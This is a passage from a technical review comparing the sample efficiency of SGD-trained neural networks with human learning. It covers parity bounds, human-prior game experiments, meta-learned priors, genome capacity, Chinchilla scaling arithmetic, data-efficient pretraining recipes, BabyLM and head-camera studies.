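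Jeon and Van Roy had derived an upper bound of the same form for an optimal Bayesian learner in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022). Zhu and colleagues conclude that SGD nearly achieves the best possible sample efficiency on these problems. But they compared SGD with an upper bound on the data a Bayesian learner needs, and an actual Bayesian learner might need less.

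The formula λ/n from singular learning theory gives a rough estimate of the gap. For d = M = 128, the teacher has 16,640 parameters, so λ is at most 8,320. A Bayesian learner would then need at most about 83,000 examples to reach an excess loss of 0.1, if the formula holds at that sample size. SGD needed about 290,000 at the lower noise level and 180,000 at the higher one, or 3.5 and 2.2 times as many. The real ratios could be larger, but a factor of thousands would require λ to be thousands of times below its upper limit.

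Zhu and colleagues' result comes from well-tuned training with many passes over the data, unlike the one-pass SGD that Ben Arous and colleagues studied. Counting every width they tried, Zhu and colleagues used each example more than 1,600 times on average. When they used the teacher's own width instead of searching for a better one, the error was 2.8 times as high on average at the lower noise level.

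### The worst case and the average case

The theorems suggesting that teacher networks are too hard to learn apply to algorithms that must succeed on every possible teacher, including any designed to defeat SGD. A network with ten hidden units can compute a ten-bit parity, so parities are among the possible teachers. But Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a random network even correlating with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with the number of bits, so Zhu and colleagues, who drew their teachers at random, would almost never have drawn one.

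The Bayesian guarantee also concerns average performance over the prior. SGD could fail on every parity and still come very close to the Bayesian average, because parities contribute almost nothing to it. Parity refutes the general claim that SGD needs about as little data as Bayesian inference on any problem a network can represent, but it is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler on the tasks they measured.

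A Bayesian learner with the network's prior would also need more than 80 examples to learn the parity, because that prior gives parities very little probability. A network with ten hidden units and 1,000 inputs has about 10,000 weights. If each can be specified with about 10 bits, the prior probability of the parity is roughly 2^-100,000, and the learner's total extra surprise is at most about 100,000 bits. It might then need about 100,000 examples, which is a thousand times more than a learner whose prior favors parities would need, but far fewer than 10^23.

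Real problems may also be easier than parity because the label may depend on one hidden bit by itself and on some smaller groups of hidden bits, as well as on the full group. SGD can then find the single bit first and use it to find a pair, then a group of three. Dandi and colleagues describe earlier work in which this structure is called a staircase. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent language and programming tasks contain parity-like searches without such steps.

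### Would a person do any better?

Brains have limited computing power, so they can't test 2^128 keys either. A person would probably also fail to find ten hidden positions by looking at random strings of 1,000 bits, even after seeing millions of them. These theorems show that SGD can be very far from Bayesian inference, but they don't show that the brain comes any closer. Statistical-query bounds would also apply to a brain that learned only by averaging noisy signals over many experiences.

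The bounds might not apply to people who remember individual examples and reason about them. Someone who knew linear algebra and suspected that the labels were a parity could use a computer to find it from about 1,000 noiseless examples. But a language model that can write and run a program could do the same, so this would compare prior knowledge and tools rather than SGD and the brain's learning rule.

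Choosing the examples would make a much bigger difference. If the 1,000 bits were switches and the label were a lamp, a person could flip one switch at a time and note which ones change the lamp. They would find all ten relevant switches in at most 1,001 observations, with hardly any calculation. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that the information exponent also no longer predicts SGD's performance well when the learner chooses its own inputs. An experiment that let people flip the switches but trained a network on random strings would make people look vastly more efficient, even if their advantage came entirely from choosing their inputs.

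## Experiments that remove or supply prior knowledge

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should learn more slowly when an experimenter makes that knowledge useless, and networks should learn faster when they start with similar knowledge. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with games and invented languages.

### Disguising a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They didn't tell players the goal. They then made disguised versions with the same underlying structure and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version.

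| What the version hid or changed | Average minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is (all became plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| The same, with the objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
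| The direction of gravity, or of the arrow keys | About 3 | More than 3.3 |
| All the visual clues about objects | 20 | 40 |

With all these clues hidden, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes is probably too low, because so many people gave up that the experimenters had to more than double the pay.

Misleading clues slowed people down more than having no clues. People took 6.1 minutes when enemies looked like coins and ladders looked like fire, compared with 4.3 minutes when everything was a plain block. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Like the learner that expects a cut-off, people do worse when the world doesn't match their prior.

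The main game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a network. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, and about 6,500 when it was disguised. The network, which got an extra reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million either way. In further tests, hiding the objects or their meaning did not significantly affect the network. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because a convolutional network's sliding window builds in the assumption that they do.

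The disguise therefore reduced people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. If hiding every clue slowed people elevenfold on the small game too, the factor would fall to about 120. The remaining advantage could come from knowledge that the disguise didn't remove, since players still knew that games have goals and that unsupported things fall. When the designers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The remaining advantage could also come from the network's poor exploration or from SGD itself.

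### Patterns with and without a rule

Disguising a game can also make it harder to see, which would slow people down even if they had no prior knowledge. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) kept the display the same and changed only the patterns behind it. The player uncovers tiles on a 7 × 7 grid, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In the original boards, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical shape.

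To make boards with similar statistics but no explicit rule, the researchers trained a network to predict each tile of the original boards from the other 48. They then started with a random board and redrew one tile at a time using the network's predictions, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards had nearly the same proportion of red tiles as the originals, and neighbouring tiles matched about as often.

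People did better on the boards that followed a rule, while the main type of network did slightly better on the imitations. Three other network designs also did better on the imitations. People beat the main type of network on seven of the eight rules. On a symmetrical board, for instance, most people chose a tile that had to be red by symmetry, while the network chose one that had to be blue.

This supports the idea that people's advantage depends on a prior that favours simple rules. But a network generated the imitation boards, so they may contain patterns that are easy for networks to learn, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the networks, unlike the people, trained on each kind of board beforehand. It does show that training on many examples of a rule doesn't necessarily give a network the prior that a person would use.

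### Building in what people know

Programs that start with human-like assumptions can learn as quickly as people. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) tested this with handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. After seeing one example of a character, people had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters, and they were wrong 4.5% of the time. The paper's program, built on the assumption that writers form characters from pen strokes, was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a convolutional network.

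The program had learned from 30 other alphabets what strokes usually look like and how they fit together. It also had recordings of the pen's movements, while the network had only the finished images. The program's advantage therefore came from better data as well as its assumptions.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, applied the idea to 90 games and compared their program, EMPA, with 300 people. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects that move, have goals and affect one another on contact. It learns a new game in a cycle:

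1. It uses Bayes' rule to score possible descriptions of the game, which specify how each kind of object behaves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses.
2. It looks for contacts between kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, since these are the most informative.
3. It uses the most probable description to simulate possible moves and plan a route to its goal.

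With only ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, but identifying one takes only about 125 bits. A player who finishes within 1,000 actions, as people generally did, would need to learn an average of just an eighth of a bit per action.

Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how quickly. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs on about two thirds. DDQN, a standard game-playing network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

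These numbers exaggerate how slow SGD has to be. People usually finished while DDQN was still exploring at random, and it wasn't designed to learn quickly. EMPA didn't have to learn to see objects, because it received a list of them and their positions. It also described games in a language that programmers had developed for games like these, so its prior already included rules very close to the true ones.

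Besides a good prior over rules, EMPA needed a good way to explore. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration method with mostly random actions, it failed badly on many games. Because EMPA doesn't learn by SGD, its success doesn't show how fast a network would learn with the same knowledge.

### The same network with a better start

The most direct way to test whether slow learning comes from SGD or from its starting point is to change only the starting point. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on form a language whose rule is "repeat AB".

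They based their prior on the one in *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022), which describes a Bayesian program that can learn many such languages from ten or fewer strings. The prior favours languages with short definitions. McCoy and Griffiths transferred it to an LSTM text network by *meta-learning*, or training a network to be good at learning:

1. Draw a language from the prior and generate some strings for training and others for testing.
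2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's parameters so that a future copy would learn this language better.
5. Repeat with a new language, 25,000 times in all.

The result is a set of starting parameters, which McCoy and Griffiths compared with ordinary ones on 56 languages held out of the meta-learning. Both networks had the same architecture and training procedure on each new language. The ordinary network needed about ten times as many strings as the Bayesian program to reach a given score, while the meta-learned network nearly matched the program. SGD could therefore learn quickly on this task, and most of the tenfold gap came from the starting parameters.

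The network was also much faster to run, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

The advantage was much smaller when McCoy and Griffiths trained the same networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. With half the text, the better start reduced perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7, while doubling the text reduced the ordinary network's perplexity to 19.75. On a logarithmic scale, the better start gave about 18% of the benefit of doubling the text, equivalent to adding about 13% more text. With all the text, it reduced perplexity by only 0.08, equivalent to adding perhaps 2% more. A prior for simple formal languages evidently lacks most of what would help with English.

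*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) used the same approach to help networks learn new concepts from a few examples. It isn't clear how well the approach would work for current language models, because McCoy and Griffiths found it less effective with transformers, the type of network most of these models use.

### Did the network really acquire a prior?

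Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, argue that McCoy and Griffiths did not distil a Bayesian prior into their network. A Bayesian prior gives a probability to every hypothesis and continues to influence the result throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths changed only where SGD starts, and SGD then minimised an ordinary loss that had no prior in it.

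Well and colleagues also found that the good results depended on stopping early. McCoy and Griffiths had trained for only 6 to 15 epochs on small datasets. Training for about 50 more epochs made the network fit the training strings better but generally made it worse at predicting new ones, especially in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

Estimating a mean shows why this happens. With a learning rate of 0.01, one pass over ten measurements moves the estimate about a tenth of the way from the initial guess to their average. Fifty passes move it more than 99% of the way, so almost nothing remains of the initial guess. A Bayesian learner would count each measurement only once. Stopping early can therefore preserve some influence from a good starting point, but the experimenter has to choose when to stop.

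They also criticize the score for considering only the 25 most common strings in a language. Well and colleagues tested a language whose strings consist of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the network got a perfect score, but it put the end of the string in the wrong place once there were more than 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any number of As.

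This failure matters less for ordinary prediction than for deciding whether the network has learned the rule. In this language, strings with more than 38 As turn up about twice in 10 million draws. After ten training strings, none with more than four As, the network could correctly place the end of strings with as many as 51. But on a test that gave common strings the most weight, its loss was 12% higher than the Bayesian program's after 1,000 strings and still 8% higher after 100,000. So even with the better start, SGD didn't learn everything it could have from the data.

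Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether the better start contains a preference for simple rules. They meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complicated ones, drawing both from the same set of 5,000. Both groups later learned new languages about equally well. Meta-training on a single language could help as much as using the whole set, if that language required something like counting. The benefit disappeared in a similar type of network that can't learn to count.

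They conclude that meta-learning gave the networks a useful mechanism, probably a counter, rather than a preference for simplicity, although they didn't look inside the networks for one. This changes the explanation for the gain in sample efficiency more than it changes the result. A built-in counter is also an inductive bias, and SGD needed fewer examples when it didn't have to learn one.

### Practice on patterns and pictures

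Developers may be able to give larger networks a better start without language. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells repeatedly change according to a rule about their neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used small neural networks as the rules and trained language models on 164 million tokens of the resulting patterns before giving them any text. This improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made training converge up to 1.6 times faster. It helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

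To predict such a pattern, a model has to infer the rule from earlier steps and then apply it, which may be useful practice for reading text. The benefit was mostly in the attention layers, where small networks also do much of their early learning about how to store facts. Still, a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with the gap in word counts. The more important evidence about SGD is that training first on fewer than 200 million tokens with no words in them can work better than training first on ten times as much text.

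The form of the data can also supply or hide prior knowledge. ARC is a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. A language model usually reads a grid as a sequence of symbols, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are at least 30 symbols apart. This makes it harder for the network to tell which cells are neighbours, a little like the way Dubey and colleagues' disguises made it harder for human players to recognise what was in a game.

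*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treated the grids as pictures instead. The researchers trained a vision transformer from scratch on ARC data alone, then fine-tuned it on the few examples in each new puzzle. The model solved 60.4% of the puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, which is close to the average human score. SGD could thus learn many new rules from a handful of examples when the model had assumptions suited to pictures and had already trained on other puzzles. People's speed on these puzzles may also depend heavily on their visual experience.

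### Can a genome hold such a prior?

Patel is right that evolution can't have stored a trained network's weights in the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to encode, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters is about 2,600 times larger. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses would take far more space than the genome has.

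The language a person encounters contains much less information than the genome could hold. At about one bit per character, Patel's 200 million words contain roughly 1 billion bits, about a sixth of the genome's capacity.

Only part of the genome is available for this. About 1.5% of it codes for proteins, and comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth. That tenth is about 620 million bits, or 78 megabytes, and it also has to specify the rest of the body. Many genes work in both the brain and other organs, so there is no exact figure for the brain's share. If it were a tenth of the preserved part, it would be about 8 megabytes.

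Whether 8 megabytes is too little depends on the learner. An ideal Bayesian learner that considers every possible program already gives a weight of about 2^-B to any prior that can be written in B bits. Building that prior in would therefore reduce the learner's total surprise by at most about B bits. For an 8-megabyte prior, the reduction could be up to about 62 million bits, or 6% of the information in those 200 million words.

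That limit doesn't apply to learners with limited computation. In the parity problem, a 78-bit hint giving the ten hidden positions would save SGD more than 10^23 examples. If the brain faces searches like this, even a short inherited hint could save it an enormous amount of experience.

The genome can also specify a procedure instead of its result. The LSTM in McCoy and Griffiths's experiment has about 17 million parameters, but a short program can sample the languages and run the meta-learning that sets those parameters. Rules for generating cellular automata are also short. A developing brain might similarly learn from activity it generates itself, and the waves in a chick's retina before hatching may be an example, though none of these experiments tests this.

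This shows only that the genome is large enough to hold a powerful prior. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the priors that matter most in their game also appear earliest in childhood. Infants as young as two months have a basic notion of objects, and they begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They don't learn to quickly recognise individual objects, or to judge which surfaces are safe to walk on, until about 18 months or later.

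However, the game gives only weak support for this ranking. The versions that tested the early priors took people longer partly because they also hid one of the late priors. Hiding what the objects were raised the time by a factor of 2.4, to 4.3 minutes, and adding decoys to the plain blocks raised it by a further factor of 1.8, to 7.7 minutes. The other pair shows the same pattern, with factors of 2.6 for surfaces and 1.6 for similarity. Measured this way, the late priors are more important. Also, a two-month-old has already had hundreds of hours of experience, so an early prior isn't necessarily inherited.

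*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) proposes distilling a plausible set of innate assumptions into a network, then training it on video from cameras that children wear on their heads. If the network learned as much as a child from the same video, researchers could remove the assumptions one at a time to see which ones it needed.

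## Networks trained on small amounts of data

Developers of language models have usually tried to save computation rather than text, so part of the gap in word counts could come from that choice. Researchers can test this by fixing the amount of text and increasing the computation. Such tests are also of practical use because computation is growing faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that computation for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while text on the web grows by 3%.

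### The compute-optimal trade

A language model with N parameters needs about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations to train on D tokens. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best compromise. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

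loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, A/N^a is the size term, and B/D^b is the data term. Almost every token in these runs was new to the model, so D measured both how much text the model had seen and how long it had trained. The data term therefore combines the extra loss from too few examples with the extra loss from too few updates.

If a developer makes the model 1% larger, the size term falls by about a% of its value. The budget then allows 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about b% of its value. At the best compromise the two changes cancel:

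a × size term = b × data term

DeepMind had earlier built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and clearly outperformed it. The calculation does not penalize the use of extra text.

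### What an infinitely large network would save

The same formula gives the most data that size alone could save, starting from a compute-optimal model:

1. Call the data term T. The size term is then (b/a) × T, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × T.
2. In an infinitely large network the size term vanishes. The data term can grow to (1 + b/a) × T before the loss is back where it started.
3. The data term is proportional to 1/D^b, so the network can reach the old loss with fewer tokens, by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

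The factor depends only on the exponents. The original values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give a factor of about 8.5, but they came from a faulty fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the runs by reading the colours of the dots in a published graph. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the published exponents were too heavily rounded. Their own fit gives a factor of 7.1. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to runs on a different body of web text, and their exponents also give 7.1.

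The formula assumes that the two penalties are independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that its errors grow where a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

The derivation above still works, because k applies to the whole sum.

| Fit | a | b | Most that size can save |
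|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, first set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, second set of runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The ordinary formula, fitted to the same two sets of runs, would give data savings by factors of about 14 and 8. If Videau and colleagues are right about the interaction, making a network larger saves less data than that formula implies.

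Patel's factor of about ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is therefore roughly correct, though slightly high. A finite network would save less data. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, and he takes the brain to have 100 trillion synapses. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, enlarging a compute-optimal model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would cut the data it needs to about a quarter. Patel also says, correctly, that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. If the exponents were equal, they would have to be about 0.1 to give a thousandfold saving, which is far below any of the fits. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

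### Small models and cheap answers

Many models are far from the compute-optimal point, though. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters now trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter, about fifty times Chinchilla's ratio. (A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.) *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that developers pay to run models as well as to train them. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many customers is willing to train it on more text to make it good.

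A small network needs many more tokens than a large one to reach the same loss. For a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 5.2 trillion tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a size term of about 0.20 and a data term of about 0.05, so about 80% of the avoidable loss comes from the model's limited size. An infinitely large network could reach the same total loss with about a hundredth of the tokens. To match the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, it would need about one-eleventh of the tokens.

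Small models may be trained on up to 100 times more data than is compute-optimal so that they use less compute per answer. For the largest models, the compute-optimal calculation gives about the right amount of data.

### Where the formula stops working

Branwen objects to using the formula this way. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to one kind of network, trained with one recipe that aimed to save computation, so Branwen thinks it gives only a loose lower bound on how efficiently networks could use data under other recipes. The formula has no variable for repeated passes over the data, protection against memorisation, or averaging several networks, so it can't predict how much data these techniques would save.

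It may also be wrong about the training method it does describe. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high. Those runs had the least text for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and an infinitely large network trained on a finite corpus would have far less. Kim and colleagues found that at 200 million tokens, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it used the extra parameters to memorise the training text. So with ordinary methods, making a network larger beyond a certain point can increase the amount of data it needs.

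*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla formula's advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and data is dependable. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions of the loss got worse the further it had to extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit it. Patel's calculation depends on a loss predicted at the most extreme extrapolation possible. It counters the claim that developers can close the gap just by enlarging today's models, but it doesn't establish a limit on SGD's sample efficiency.

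### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to need less text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a corpus were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes added less and less. Four passes take the same computation as one pass over four times as much text, so repetition cuts the text needed by nearly a factor of four without extra computation. Developers who still have unused text gain nothing from repetition, because new text is at least as good.

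Kim and colleagues asked what a developer could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. They made two changes to a baseline that already used the best number of passes over the data and the best model size they could find for ordinary training.

The first change was much stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so makes memorisation harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With stronger weight decay, larger models were again better than smaller ones. The second change was to train an ensemble of networks on the same text from different random starts and average the scores they gave to each possible next token.

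| Recipe with 200 million tokens | Data the baseline would need | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times as much | Measured |
| The same, infinitely large | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Measured |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

These factors come from turning a scaling law around. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives the law for the baseline as

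loss = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23

with D in billions of tokens. The extrapolated ensemble has a loss of 3.17. Putting that on the left gives a D of about 1.07 billion, slightly more than five times the 200 million tokens it used. With so small an exponent, a modest improvement in loss is worth a lot of data.

Both changes bring training closer to Bayesian inference. In plain SGD, weight decay has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Averaging networks roughly approximates averaging over the posterior, and in Izmailov and colleagues' experiment it closed most of the gap to the Bayesian learner. Ordinary pretraining on little text therefore seems to need a few times more data than the same kind of network could learn the same amount from. The true factor may be larger, because nobody has sampled the posterior of a language model of this size.

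Kim and colleagues also had a 300-million-parameter network write text, then trained a new network of the same design on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network did better than the first. The generated text contained no new evidence, so the first round of training must have left some of the evidence in the original tokens unused, as with replay in the Atari games. Training a single 300-million-parameter network on text from an ensemble of eight preserved 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so the final model needn't take as much compute to run as the ensemble.

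For 200 million tokens, Chinchilla's ratio gives a model with 10 million parameters, trained for one pass over the data. Under Kim and colleagues' rule for setting up ensembles, the five large models would each make 16 passes. The ensemble would take about 11,000 times as much computation as the Chinchilla model, and would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of four compared with a well-tuned baseline.

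The largest gain in data efficiency reported in their paper is 17.5-fold. They continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, and an ensemble of eight slightly outscored a single model trained on 73 billion. Part of that gain comes from the single model's weak settings, which were taken from an earlier paper. On 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes raised the average score from 30.6% to 35.8% before ensembling, which added another 4.8 points.

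### Results from 2026 and synthetic text

*q0* (2026) describes training for a very large number of passes on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters. The tests were three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday physics and school science. A standard recipe called nanochat averaged 39% after 100 million tokens, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing. Nanochat needed 1.6 billion tokens, 16 times as many, to match the best version of q0.

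The baseline in the same paper already reached 12.2, so most of that factor didn't come from the new method. Nanochat also improves very slowly in this range, from 64.3% at 1 billion tokens to 66.0% at 1.6 billion, so a difference of one or two points can look like a large saving in data.

A developer can also use computation to generate new text from existing text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a corpus, trained a model to generate one document from the other, and added its output to the training data. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. If performance grows with the logarithm of the data, 60% of that improvement corresponds to about six times as much real text. Finding the pairs, training the generating model and producing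 the documents all take extra computation.

The megadocs paper found that long synthetic documents worked better than simple rephrasing on long texts such as Wikipedia articles. Training on cellular automata reduced the amount of both text and computation needed, so using data more efficiently doesn't always take more computation.

It isn't clear whether these savings would hold in a much larger training run. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar scaling laws for all their recipes, which implies that the savings are a constant factor at any size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that repeated and paraphrased text became a worse substitute for new text as models and corpora grew. Its largest model had 600 million parameters. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is 25,000 times the size of Kim and colleagues'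 largest, so neither result is much evidence about training at that scale.

### A child's share of words

Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge train networks on 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests. Many competitors tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first, and most of them gained little or nothing.

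One of the main tests, BLiMP, gives a model two nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The winner of the 2024 round, described in *GPT or BERT: why not both?*, got about 81% right after training on 10 million words and about 86% after 100 million. Individual adults agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. The comparison is rough because the contest uses only some of BLiMP's sentences, but networks trained on about as many words as a child encounters come close to adult performance on grammar.

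These models do badly on tests of world knowledge. In another test, they decide which of two situations fits a description, for instance whether something is in front of a person or behind them. The 2024 winner scored about 58%, while guessing would give 50% and people rarely make mistakes. People seldom state such facts, so a child learns them mostly by looking at things and handling them. According to the findings of the 2024 round (Hu and colleagues), no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines, even though adding pictures should help.

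The same report found that entries using more computation tended to do better. Competitors were making many passes over the words, practice that children don't get. For 2025, the organisers limited everyone to ten passes and added a track in which a model could learn from a teacher model's feedback.

### Through a child's eyes

Head-camera video is closer to a child's own experience. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) used 61 hours of video recorded by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time. A network was trained to give similar representations to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different representations to frames and words that didn't occur together.

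The network was then given a word such as "ball" and picked the matching image from four frames of the child's video. It was right 62% of the time over 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67%. So 61 hours of video were enough for the network to link many common words to what they refer to, without built-in knowledge of language. The score fell to about 35% when the test used clean pictures of unfamiliar objects instead of frames from the same home, whereas a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" will usually recognise a ball they haven't seen before.

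In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without any words. On average, their best networks reached 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Networks that filled in hidden parts of a picture got rough outlines and colours right but struggled with details.

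Neither experiment shows that a network can match a child. The networks did worse than the child, but they also trained on only 1% to 3% of what the child saw over the period. A head-mounted camera also doesn't record touch, and the network can't choose where to look. A fair test would require training the network on recordings of nearly all of one child's waking hours, then asking the child and the network the same questions.

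### How much of the gap this covers

The disclosed corpora are about 130,000 to 360,000 times larger than what a 12-year-old has heard, by the higher BabyLM estimate. Repeating text reduces the data needed by nearly a factor of four, and Kim and colleagues' best extrapolated recipe reduces it by another factor of five compared with a baseline that already repeats its text. The combined reduction is a factor of about 20, similar to the factor of 16 in q0. Dividing by 20 leaves a ratio of 6,500 to 18,000.

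If a small model was trained on far more text than is compute-optimal, making it larger could cut the data it needs by another factor of ten or so. We can't multiply the hundredfold saving for such a model by the factor of 20, because Kim and colleagues' recipe already assumes unlimited model size. Known methods therefore account for a little over one of the five orders of magnitude for the largest models and perhaps two for small ones, which leaves three or four unexplained.

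This remainder is still a ratio of inputs, so it also reflects everything else the network learned from its text. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, a network trained on about as many words as a child encounters scores within a few points of adults, which leaves hardly any gap to explain. But it scores little better than chance on tests of everyday world knowledge, and none of these training methods comes close to fixing that.

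### Branwen's very large networks

Branwen thinks developers have been trying the wrong combinations of network size and amount of data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he labels speculative, he proposes networks with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million carefully chosen words. His idea builds on *grokking*, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule behind them.

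Branwen suggests that today's models converge early on a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts. In his view, a very large network trained with strong weight decay and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls would keep leaving such solutions until it reached one that generalises. It would appear to be failing for most of its training and would retain little of the text it was trained on. Branwen compares this to people, who forget nearly everything they read and develop in stages.

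Nobody has tested this at the size he has in mind, and he says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters. One pass of a 100-trillion-parameter network over 100 million words would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, only a seventh of the compute used to train Gopher. But storing the parameters at 16 bits each would take 200 terabytes, and grokking can require thousands of passes.

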